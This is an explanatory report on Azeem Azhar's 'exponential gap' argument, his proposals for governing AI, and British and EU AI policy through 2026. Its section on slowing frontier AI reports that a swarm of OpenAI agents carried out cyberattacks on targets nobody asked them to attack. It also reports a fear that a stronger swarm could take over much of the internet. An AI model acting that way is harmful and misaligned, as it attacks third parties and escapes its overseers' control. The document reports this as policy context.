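# Azeem Azhar and Exponential View on AI governance, regulation and UK policy

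## What is Exponential View, and what does Azhar mean by the exponential gap?

Azeem Azhar is a British entrepreneur, investor and writer who leads Exponential View, a research and media company in London. He began as a journalist for The Economist and The Guardian, and later founded PeerIndex, a data analytics firm. He launched the Exponential View newsletter in 2015, according to *Business in the Exponential Age*, DLD's interview with him. By May 2022 he had invested in AI start-ups and was on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, according to the introduction to a talk he gave in Cambridge that month (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Azeem Azhar: Exponential*, 2022).

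In November 2026 Exponential View had a team of about ten, a podcast, two newsletter editions a week and nearly 170,000 subscribers on the newsletter platform Substack, according to *Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026). Subscriptions are its largest source of revenue. The company also publishes the AI Investment Brief, a weekly newsletter for professional investors, and the two newsletters share material. On 10 November, in *Madness and mayhem* (2026), Azhar gave his general readers the views he had sent to the investors a day earlier, including a forecast that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would make data centres more expensive, which would favour the largest cloud companies. Some of his views on policy therefore also serve as market analysis, though there is nothing improper in this. Azhar's website also advertises talks and workshops on the thesis of his book.

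He published that book in September 2021, as *Exponential* in Britain and *The Exponential Age* in the United States. In it he argues that several important technologies improve at compounding rates while institutions adapt step by step. He counts laws, regulators, companies, political bodies and social norms as institutions. As a result, there is a widening gap between what technology can do and what institutions are ready to handle, which he calls the exponential gap. He uses the idea to connect seemingly unrelated disputes, such as those over monopoly law, gig work and cyberattacks.

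### Which technologies count

Time reports that the book defines an exponential technology as one that improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly the same cost, for several decades. Azhar said "at least 10%" in a 2021 interview with Microsoft, but the difference is negligible in practice. Improvement here means more performance for the same money, so a solar panel that delivers the same power for half the price has improved twofold, and a chip that doubles in both speed and price has not improved. Because the improvement must continue for decades, a product that only sells fast for a few years does not qualify.

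Azhar finds the pattern in four fields: computing (including AI), biology, energy and manufacturing. All four are also general-purpose technologies, meaning many parts of an economy can use them. In an interview about the book for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he compares such technologies with the printing press and electricity. The rates below come from his 2021 talk to software executives, *Azeem Azhar: Exponential Gap*, and from slides by Azhar (2021).

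| Field | Measure | Yearly change Azhar gives |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computing power per dollar | Up 44–45% |
| Biology | Cost of reprogramming cells | Down 50% |
| Energy | Price of lithium-ion battery packs | Down about 20% |
| Energy | Price of solar modules | 12.6% improvement |
| Manufacturing | Price-performance of 3D printing | Up 29% |

At 44% a year, computing power per dollar doubles in just under two years, while solar, at 12.6%, takes almost six. Both rates exceed the threshold, but they would place quite different demands on a regulator.

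### Why costs keep falling

Azhar starts his explanation with Wright's law, which comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time the total number of airframes built doubled, the unit cost fell by about 15%, because the engineers got better at building them. If the first unit costs C, the nth costs C × n^(−b), where b is about 0.23 for a 15% fall per doubling. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about a fifth as much as the first.

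He prefers this to the more famous Moore's law, the observation that chips get denser, and so more powerful for the same price, every couple of years. In Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate*, a November 2021 interview, he recalls wondering when he was young what would happen if everybody in the industry went on strike for two years. Chips would not get faster, because people have to make things to learn how to make them better. Moore's law holds only because an industry organises itself to keep it true.

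Two other forces speed up the learning. The first is standard parts, which enlarge the market for each component. Once satellite builders adopted the CubeSat, a common format for small satellites, they could use cheap consumer components, and rockets could carry standard loads. The second is networks of trade, finance and information, which open larger markets and spread new techniques faster. A machine-learning researcher can now publish a method with its code, and developers elsewhere may have it working within weeks.

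Under Wright's law, costs fall with cumulative production rather than with time, as Azhar acknowledges in Singularity Radio's *How Exponential Technologies are Transforming Society*, a podcast from about a year after the book. If demand doubles slowly, learning is slow. At Wright's rate of 15% per doubling, a technology meets Azhar's 10% threshold only while its cumulative output doubles about every 20 months. Governments can influence how fast that happens. Azhar credits German subsidies with creating much of the early demand for solar panels, which let manufacturers, particularly in China, cut costs as they produced more. So in his account institutions do not only trail behind technology, since in at least one of his four fields a state helped to determine how fast it improved.

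### Why people and institutions lag

Azhar's first explanation for the gap is that people underestimate compound growth. He cites a study that asked Swedish adults what 100 kronor would grow to in 30 years at 7% interest. The median answer was 410 kronor, but the correct answer is 761. Businesses make the same mistake. In the 1980s the consultancy McKinsey forecast about 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but the actual number passed 100 million.

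In his own summary of *The Exponential Age*, written when the book was new, Azhar says that people sometimes overestimate the effects of rapid change and sometimes underestimate them, and that the indirect effects are even harder to foresee. Regulators could correct their errors by forecasting faster change if they had simply underestimated its speed, but not if they cannot tell in which direction they are wrong.

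The second cause is that institutions exist to hold things steady. Azhar told Microsoft that they are "meant to stand stock still", and he said in his talk to the software executives that an institution that changed every day would be a fad. His most extreme case is the Catholic Church, which condemned Galileo in 1633 and took until 1992 to reverse the judgment. Companies are slow to change too. Irving Wladawsky-Berger recounts in a March 2022 essay on the book that Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, when it sold 90% of America's photographic film, and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

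Competition law is an example of a rule that no longer fits the companies it governs, because they operate in conditions its drafters did not have in mind. In the 2021 talk, Azhar said that the usual tests for monopoly are based on harm to consumers through rising prices or declining innovation. A technology company that gives its product away can reasonably say that it overcharges nobody, even as it comes to dominate its market.

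### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a technology improves by 10% a year, compounded, while an institution adds 10% of its *starting* level each year. These figures are not Azhar's data.

| Years | Technology | Institution | Technology ÷ institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 4 | 4.4 |

In the first year, the technology and the institution advance by the same amount. After a decade the institution is only slightly behind, and a sensible official might not be worried. Most of the gap opens in the last ten years.

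Real exponential technologies can change much faster than this. *Exponential change creates a growing gap between the old and new* (Belton, 2021), an interview with Azhar for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, gives the price of a transistor as $150 in 1958 and 15 cents in 1972. The price fell a thousandfold in 14 years, or about 39% a year, halving roughly every 17 months.

### How well the argument holds up

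Exponential trends can flatten, as some of Azhar's own examples did. He told the software executives in 2021 that the price of sequencing a human genome had stopped falling at just under $1,000. He attributed this to the state of competition in the market and expected the price to drop to $10 or less within a few years. In Cambridge in May 2022, he said that an exponential curve fitted Netflix's revenues "until this year". Wright's law gives a reason to expect such flattening, since no product can keep doubling its cumulative output every 20 months forever.

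His answer, on Singularity Radio, borrows from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Each technique follows an S-curve, performing poorly at first, improving quickly and then levelling off. By then engineers have usually found another technique, and the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. On chips, he argued in 2021 that even if transistors stop shrinking, the industry will find more computing power through new chip designs, cloud computing or eventually quantum machines. He acknowledged that people could dispute whether the general theory was robust, but said he had not found a better one. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a scholarly study, supports him on computing. It finds that over long enough periods every performance measure it examined improved even faster than exponentially. That evidence does not extend to gene sequencing or 3D printing, where the case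 for another S-curve needs separate support.

A deeper difficulty is measuring how fast institutions change. Technology can be tracked through figures such as the price of a transistor, but there is no agreed unit for the speed of an institution, and the result depends heavily on the number one picks. If the institution in the example added 50% of its starting level each year instead of 10%, it would still move in a straight line but would stay ahead of the technology until the 29th year. A compounding curve always overtakes a straight line eventually, but a government cannot work out from this whether the gap is already open or a generation away. It is also not obvious that institutions move in straight lines, since they may do nothing for decades and then pass a law in a month.

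Asked in Cambridge whether the answer was to speed up institutions or slow down technology, Azhar said that slowing the underlying learning would be hard. He also conceded that drawing technology as a line leaves out its direction, which people can shape. His summary of the book calls the gap an "analytical tool". That is a fair description, since the gap helps people notice when a rule no longer fits what it governs, though it is much less useful for measuring the size of the mismatch.

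Speed may also not be the main problem. Tech Brew suggested to Azhar that the gap can leave technologies regulated too much or too little, since the US aviation regulator was arguably holding back delivery drones while AI faced few legal limits. Azhar agreed that regulators can be slow and attached to old precedents. He also blamed fifty years of political attacks on the public sector and the strength of corporate lobbying, causes he said he wrote about less. Teaching regulators about compounding will not help those that lack staff or that powerful companies have persuaded not to act. Azhar's remedies, which include more flexible rules, address slow regulation more directly than these political causes.

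The last objection accepts that technology is advancing quickly but denies that society has to keep pace. Wladawsky-Berger notes that such lags date back to the Industrial Revolution, and that economies often need decades to get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology because firms must first reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails decades behind its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They give the example of drug development, where AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs but clinical trials still take years. On this view, the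 gap that matters is between institutions and the technology people actually use. That gap is narrower than the one Azhar describes, and slower change can allow time to shape the results.

Azhar partly answered this in his 2021 interviews, though he was not replying to these authors. Adoption itself is speeding up. By the figures in Belton's interview, the telephone and the car each took more than 50 years to reach 75% of Americans, mobile phones and the internet took about 25, and smartphones took under ten. He told the software executives that this is partly because new products can build on old ones. Television spread fast because homes already had electricity, and TikTok because people already had smartphones. This is good evidence about consumers but weaker evidence about hospitals or courts, where changing the work around a tool is harder and takes longer than buying it.

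Both sides think institutions need to change. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform but also value institutions as a source of stability. Azhar said in Cambridge that societies were in a period of adjustment rather than "hopelessly lost". The two sides disagree about how long the adjustment can safely take, which probably varies by problem. A medicines regulator may have years before AI changes what reaches patients. Cyberattacks, which Azhar's book treats as part of the exponential gap, leave less time, because attackers do not have to wait for a hospital or ministry to reorganise.

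## How does Azhar think institutions should govern AI?

In a May 2022 talk at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge, Azhar proposed a modest remedy for cyberattacks, a badge of approval for connected devices whose makers promised to provide software updates. He said that an invader once had to send ships and tanks to reach British infrastructure, but could now get in through anyone permanently connected to the internet, or through a smart light bulb. At the time, companies could sell such devices without planning to update their software. The badge would show buyers which products would stay secure, and officials could check one promise instead of thousands of gadgets. The weakness is that the makers of the cheapest bulbs would not have to apply for a badge. Since April 2024, Britain has made part of the idea compulsory by requiring manufacturers of connected devices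 to state how long they will provide security updates.

Several of his larger proposals also set one lasting condition for a whole market, so that regulators do not need a new rule for every product.

### Platforms, data and workers

Azhar's book recommends limiting the power of large platforms through interoperability, which lets users communicate and move their data between competing services. Zawya's *Hitting the brakes on tech's runaway train*, a review of the book, quotes him calling it "the kryptonite to the winner-take-all power of network effects". A network effect arises when each new member makes a service more useful to the others. A new social network with better software may still fail because everyone's friends are on another one. With interoperability, a LinkedIn user could read friends' posts on Instagram or Twitter, so people could choose one service without losing touch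 with friends on another. Gig workers could bid for jobs from dozens of employers and take their track record with them.

Governments would probably have to compel this, since a dominant platform has little reason to help its rivals. Competition authorities would then depend less on price-based tests of monopoly, which work poorly for free products, because they could require access and rely largely on competition from rivals to restrain the platform.

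Interoperability could, however, expose the data of users' friends, whose posts contain their own data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app that could also read information about its users' friends. Interoperability also depends on shared technical standards, which Azhar himself says make technology improve faster. A rule that weakens the largest companies could therefore give regulators more new products to deal with.

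Interoperability would also do less about AI than about social media. A chatbot does not become much more useful to someone because their friends use it, and the companies that build frontier AI get much of their advantage from compute and research staff, which interoperability does not redistribute.

The book's discussion of data draws on the digital rights activist Martin Tisné, according to *Reclaiming the technology juggernaut* (2021), a review by Drone Wars, a British group that monitors military drones. Azhar wants people to have rights against unreasonable surveillance and against the use of data to manipulate their behaviour or discriminate unfairly against them. He proposes a Digital Bill of Rights, and raises the possibility of a World Data Organisation that would enforce standards on privacy and AI worldwide. He also wants a "data commons", in which trustees would hold data for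 the common benefit.

Rights of this kind should remain useful as technology changes because they concern what happens to a person. They would apply to a lender that discriminates unfairly whether it used a spreadsheet or a language model. Courts would still have to decide what "unfair" and "unreasonable" mean, but legislators would not have to define each new technology first.

The World Data Organisation is harder to imagine, because governments would have to give it authority over their own companies and perhaps their own security services. In Cambridge, about six months after the review, Azhar said that the United Nations had not been very useful after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, had been. He did not withdraw the idea of a world body, but his remarks suggest one difficulty with it, because the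 institutions he praised were groups of countries that already worked closely together.

He also supports more collective action by workers. In *A tech evangelist with soul*, Flint expected this part of the book to annoy Amazon, Google and Tesla. Employees often learn what management software does long before a regulator hears of it, and a union can object without waiting for a new law. Azhar told the Cambridge audience that shifts in power ran through all the problems he had described, but he had not framed the book around them because he did not want to seem "super, super left wing".

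### Institutions that expect change

An audience member in Cambridge asked what makes institutions develop and what people should do about it. Azhar answered with three design principles from the book: flexibility, resilience and commonality.

Flexibility means assuming that circumstances may change. Azhar compared it to packing for Amsterdam, where the weather is unpredictable, rather than the Seychelles, where swimwear is enough. Resilience is the ability to cope when things go badly, which he said designers had neglected for forty years in favour of efficiency. For an AI regulator, it might mean paying for technical staff before an emergency requires them, though a finance ministry could easily cut that spending. He considered commonality the most important. It means that people decide together what an institution is for and which questions it should address, which he thought would make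 it more legitimate and responsive.

Azhar's practical example of flexibility was the sandbox, which some financial regulators had introduced in the previous five or ten years. A company tries out a new service under supervision, and the regulator learns about the risks before it sets permanent rules. This would suit an AI system that approves loans, because the regulator can limit the number of customers in the trial. A sandbox is harder to use for a general-purpose model that millions of people may use in its first week. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model if the trial goes badly.

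Azhar also described a Chinese approach called "let the bullets fly", in which the government allows experiments and then quickly cracks down on those it dislikes. Beijing cracked down about six months after he wrote the book. He said this might not work in a democracy, and there are good reasons to agree. A sudden crackdown is easiest for a government that courts and legislators cannot delay. The government also waits for harm to appear before acting, which is tolerable only if the harm is small enough to undo.

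### The cost of flexible rules

Azhar wants institutions to rely more on principles. He argued that they now handle so many deeply technical issues that non-experts struggle to take part, but that non-experts can understand a principle without knowing how the technology works.

Detailed rules can also become outdated. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, many state and federal bills treat AI as a single, unchanging technology, and their definitions may not cover later models. A principle is less likely to become obsolete. But a company that must make its AI "safe" cannot tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and the official who decides is in effect making law that no legislator voted for. Small companies would probably suffer most from the uncertainty, since they cannot afford a large legal department.

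Azhar has a partial answer. He said that institutions need a sense of purpose, transparency and consistency, so he does not want regulators to improvise freely. He also defends principles on democratic grounds, because they let more people join the argument. Wider participation works better for writing rules than for applying them. Suppose a law required that people be able to inspect the messages AI systems send each other. Voters could debate that law. But if the messages were long strings of numbers, only specialists could judge whether a company's translation was accurate, and the public would have to trust those specialists. Azhar acknowledged that his answer was incomplete and hoped that his second book would give more detail.

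LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes a more specific form of flexibility, which it calls "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they may need later. Legislators could debate the limits of those powers before anyone used them, which would answer much of the objection about scrutiny. One risk is that a government could acquire emergency powers and then hesitate to use them until it is too late.

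### Public participation

Commonality requires places where people can take part, and Azhar's favourite example comes from energy. For a century, electricity came from billion-pound power stations overseen by national regulators. Households and farmers in Cornwall can now install solar panels for a couple of thousand pounds and trade power locally, but rules written for a national market restrict what they can do. He called this another exponential gap and said Cape Town had a similar problem. The implied reform is to let local people decide more about the equipment they own.

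Frontier AI looks more like the old power station, since only a few companies can afford to develop it. People have to participate mostly through politics and public argument, which Azhar also thinks can change the direction of technology. He urged people to take seriously the whistleblowers Frances Haugen, who exposed internal Facebook research, and Christopher Wylie, who exposed Cambridge Analytica. He also credited the climate activist Greta Thunberg with triggering a surge in venture capital for climate technology. The sector's share of investment had more than doubled in the year after he co-wrote a report on it. This is weak evidence that public argument redirects technology, because by his own theory solar panels and batteries were getting cheaper every year, and investors might have arrived without her.

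Azhar's view on this point did change somewhat. He said he had realised after writing the book that caring about these questions is part of democratic participation, and that for 15 or 20 years people had been content with faster iPhones. This added to his earlier proposals without replacing any of them. He was open about the change, as he recommended in November 2026 when he told his and Swedback's readers that a research company must say explicitly when it changes its view.

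### From general principles to AI

In 2019 Azhar also recorded a podcast episode on AI governance with the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson. Google had appointed both to an AI ethics council that spring and dissolved it little more than a week later. The guests' arguments in the episode are not evidence of Azhar's own views.

He returned to the subject, apparently in early 2024, with Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz's introduction to the episode, *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, lists new governance mechanisms among the topics but doesn't credit Azhar with any particular one. The episode's published timestamps list public trust, checks and balances, and the roles of government and academia. Labenz reports that Azhar agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive soon but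 matter less than people expected, at least initially. If so, institutions would have some time to adjust, though how much is unclear.

In an undated World Economic Forum video, *We need to talk about a gap between technology and institutions*, Azhar warns that the gap could lead to growing "techno pessimism". The Forum introduces the video by asking how policymakers and business leaders can establish enforceable guardrails. By 2026, some of the people building frontier AI also wanted to slow it down.

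### Slowing frontier AI

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new capabilities.

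Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the case in September as head of Anthropic. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, and check its safety practices and training.
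- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Azhar has made no known public response to Amodei's essay or the July petition. His nearest statement is from Cambridge in 2022, when he gave several reasons why technology is hard to slow. He said that people cannot unlearn what they know, and that a country that forbids a technology will lose to competitors, just as Russians would rather have an iPhone than a Russian equivalent. He also said that technology brings great benefits, and credited computing and renewable energy with reducing the carbon intensity of the British economy. He wanted basic researchers to remain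 free to explore because nobody knows where future answers will come from.

Azhar was speaking about technology in general, four years before Amodei's proposal, so these remarks do not show what he thinks of it. Some of them barely conflict with it, because Amodei also expects great benefits from AI and wants companies to spend more time on safety without halting training or technical progress.

The argument from competition is more serious, but people who accept it disagree about what to do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.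 Competition is a strong reason for a country not to slow down alone for long, but it is also the main reason to seek an agreement.

Embedded evaluators are the closest of Amodei's three steps to what Azhar has proposed. Like the sandbox, they have a precedent in banking and let outsiders learn about a product during its development. But Anthropic's promise to admit them binds only Anthropic, so Amodei asks governments to require other companies to admit them too.

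That may be difficult. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such a policy does not replace a legal duty, because the company can change it at any time.

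Azhar's proposals on interoperability and data rights would have more force than his proposals for a voluntary badge or a sandbox, if legislators could pass them into law despite the same companies' opposition.

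## What has Azhar said about the Bletchley Park summit and British AI policy?

Azhar has interviewed several of the people who shaped British AI policy, but few of his own views on it are on the public record. His one known role in a British policy body dates from March 2019, when the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, appointed him to the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2019) disclosed in its announcement that he was also an adviser on AI at the consultancy Accenture and advised several smaller companies, including the identity-checking firm Onfido. He was helping to govern a body that studies the AI industry while advising companies in it.

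The institute is independent of government. It can publish research and try to persuade ministers, but it does not make rules. Azhar's other policy roles are international. The OECD lists him as a member of its expert group on AI futures and as co-chair of a World Economic Forum council on complex risks. He has no known post in the British government.

### Interviews before the summit

In October 2019 Azhar interviewed the former prime minister Tony Blair for his podcast (Exponential View, *Tony Blair*, 2019). Blair said that if he were in government again he would mobilise his whole office around the technology revolution. He argued that technology leaders must work with policymakers whether they want to or not, and that regulating the big technology companies is only a small part of the solution. Azhar's book, published two years later, proposes several new rules for these companies.

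In January 2020, Azhar was the guest on the Talking Politics podcast episode *Predictions for 2030 with Azeem Azhar*. The episode covered whether Whitehall's rigid structures would allow the civil service to work more like a technology start-up, as Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wanted. Azhar's answer is not publicly documented. The second half of the conversation appeared on Azhar's own podcast as *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, a title that summarises the argument of his guest, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman.

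Two of Azhar's other contacts later worked directly on government policy. In an undated episode, Exponential View's *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning*, he talked to the investors Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, who write an annual report on the state of AI, about recent breakthroughs and how to keep the technology safe. The government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce in June 2023. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, interviewed Azhar about his book and recommended it in *TiB 184*, an issue of his newsletter Thoughts in Between. Clifford therefore knew Azhar's argument well and liked it, but that doesn't show that it influenced the plan.

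### The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, says the government deliberately limited the agenda to the most capable general-purpose models. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* recounts a speech Sunak gave a few days before the summit, in which he warned of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and, in the most extreme case, humanity losing control of AI.

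On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which created no legal duties. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as recognising a consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the need to act together on frontier safety. China's attendance could have embarrassed Sunak at home, but Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that he had withstood the controversy. Britain used the summit to turn Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute.

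Azhar is not known to have commented publicly on the summit's focus, China's presence, the declaration or the institute, although he may have discussed them with his newsletter subscribers.

### The Action Plan, compute and energy

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, aimed to increase the use of AI across the economy. In response, ministers promised to expand Britain's public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to a statement to Parliament. They also promised AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get better access to power and help with planning approval.

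Azhar is not known to have commented publicly on the plan, or on British compute and energy costs. At the rate he gives for growth in computing power per dollar, the same money would buy about nine times as much computing power after six years. To reach the target of twenty times, the government would also have to spend a little over twice as much.

Britain's electricity prices have not followed that curve. They were four times those in the United States, according to the Social Market Foundation's *How to power AI* (2025). OpenAI's Stargate UK, the intended centrepiece of the Growth Zone in north-east England, is on hold partly because of energy costs. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports that planners approved nearly £10 billion of data centres in 2025, while developers built less than £1 billion. Part of that gap arises because a data centre takes longer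 than a year to build.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain should not try to build as much compute as the United States or China. It says the benefits of cheap AI will depend less on which models Britain can use than on whether it has the energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories to turn AI into output, so the government should find and clear blockages in those areas. If that is right, planning authorities and grid operators, which have little to do with AI regulation, are among the institutions that most need to speed up.

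### The Burnham government's proposals

In July 2026, Carnegie Endowment analysts Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that they expected the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a harsher international climate. He has since put most of his effort into diplomacy. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, which Britain would pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency. His office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

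He made the call a day after the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to him. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their letter as saying that nobody has a method for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency in this way but warns that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

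Azhar is not known to have commented on the compact. He was writing about AI that month, since he and Swedback mention his *New York Times* essay on who will end up paying for the AI boom.

### Did Britain lack expertise, legal power or political will?

As far as is known, Azhar has not publicly applied his theory to the taskforce, but the taskforce is a good test of it, because if institutions are slow by nature, this one should have been slow too. Dacombe (2026) reports in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that people inside the institute call it "a start-up in the government", which is roughly what Cummings had wanted from Whitehall.

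*On the UK Summit*, a commentary from the time, notes that the taskforce was building a very strong team after only 18 weeks, despite having to pay government salaries. It quotes Hogarth announcing that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she led work on governing artificial general intelligence. Hogarth also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run the largest public event where volunteers tried to make generative AI misbehave.

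The institute's later record is strong, which its quick hiring of good people did not guarantee. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Safety organisations around the world use its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

In December 2026, three years after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain still had no dedicated AI law. At the rate of improvement Azhar describes, computing power per dollar would have tripled in that time.

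A shortage of expertise explains little of this. The institute could have told ministers a great deal about what a law should cover. Its staff would not enforce a law in hospitals or banks, and other regulators may well know much less about AI, but a first law could have covered only frontier developers, which the institute already understood. The letter to Burnham does describe a serious lack of knowledge, but it is a lack of scientific knowledge that the companies share. Neither better recruitment in Whitehall nor a statute would remove it, although a statute could require companies to admit what they do not know.

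The institute's lack of legal power is a clearer weakness. It cannot compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The EU, by contrast, has given its officials legal powers over developers of general-purpose models.

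A British power to require testing might achieve less than it seems. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first. According to Dacombe, British officials also suspect that the US government, which Parliament cannot bind, now influences who gets access. Still, the Action Plan calls Britain the world's third-largest AI market, and few companies would readily give that up to avoid a few weeks of testing.

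Parliament could have granted this power, whatever its limits, at any time, so the obvious explanation for its absence is a lack of political will. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him as saying that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

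The argument is weak even if he is right about copyright. Most of the models that worry the institute come from the United States, and people in Britain can use them, or be attacked with them, no matter where developers trained them.

Narayan does not dismiss the risks, but he wants a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to a December report in *Business Quarter*, even though a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. That order is defensible, since a national law does little about models that companies build and release abroad. But the compact could take years to negotiate, and Parliament could give the institute a right of access in the meantime.

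The institute's success may also have given ministers a reason to be cautious about legislation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as following a delicate path, keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow. Voluntary access let Britain start quickly in 2023, but a government that depends on companies' goodwill for early access risks losing that access if it threatens them with a law.

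So a lack of political will best explains the missing law, and a lack of legal power best explains the institute's fragile position. This only partly fits Azhar's theory that institutions adapt slowly. The British state moved fast when a prime minister could act through a budget and a few appointments, and slowly when it needed legislation that powerful companies might resist. Lobbying and politics, which Azhar has said he wrote about less, explain that difference better than general institutional slowness does. This is only one case, and one fast taskforce doesn't disprove a theory about change over decades. But if political will is what's lacking, creating more start-ups inside government would give ministers better advice without making them any more likely to legislate.

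## What has Azhar said about the EU AI Act and US–China competition?

The EU has passed the kind of law that Britain has put off. *The European Union AI Act*, an early 2024 analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that schools, employers and public services use to make decisions about people, must meet a long list of requirements. Makers of chatbots and similar systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves most other uses alone. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. Their developers must document them, summarise the training data and comply with EU copyright law, though open-weight models get some exemptions. If training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that it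 poses a "systemic" risk, and the developer must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

### What Azhar told a European audience

Azhar's clearest known comment on the EU's AI rules dates from 3 December 2021, about seven months after the European Commission proposed the Act. He was a guest on Tech Fit 4 Europe, a podcast hosted by Casper Klynge, who ran Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. According to Microsoft, Azhar was optimistic about the EU's efforts and thought they struck a good balance between flexibility and firm limits, particularly on AI and data privacy. This is a paraphrase by a company that the Act would regulate, so it is fairly weak evidence of what he thought.

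On that evidence, he approved of the Act's method and had no objection to its aims. Microsoft's account records no complaint from him about the Act's timing. He did say that institutions had neither shaped the direction of technology nor adapted to it, but he meant institutions in general. The draft he praised mainly concerned particular uses of AI and changed a great deal afterwards, so his approval is not evidence of his view on the later rules for general-purpose models or the 2026 amendment.

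In the same conversation, he argued that governments cannot settle these questions without technology companies. Some of these companies own services so basic to daily life that they are in effect public infrastructure, and they may know more about what is going on than the governments whose citizens are affected. He asked what an institution that included everyone would need to look like. Involving companies makes good sense for cybersecurity, because a large software company sees attacks on its customers that no ministry can see. Involving them in decisions about their own legal duties is riskier, because the companies with the most information also have the most to gain from weak rules. They later lobbied hard over the Act.

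### Was the Act slow?

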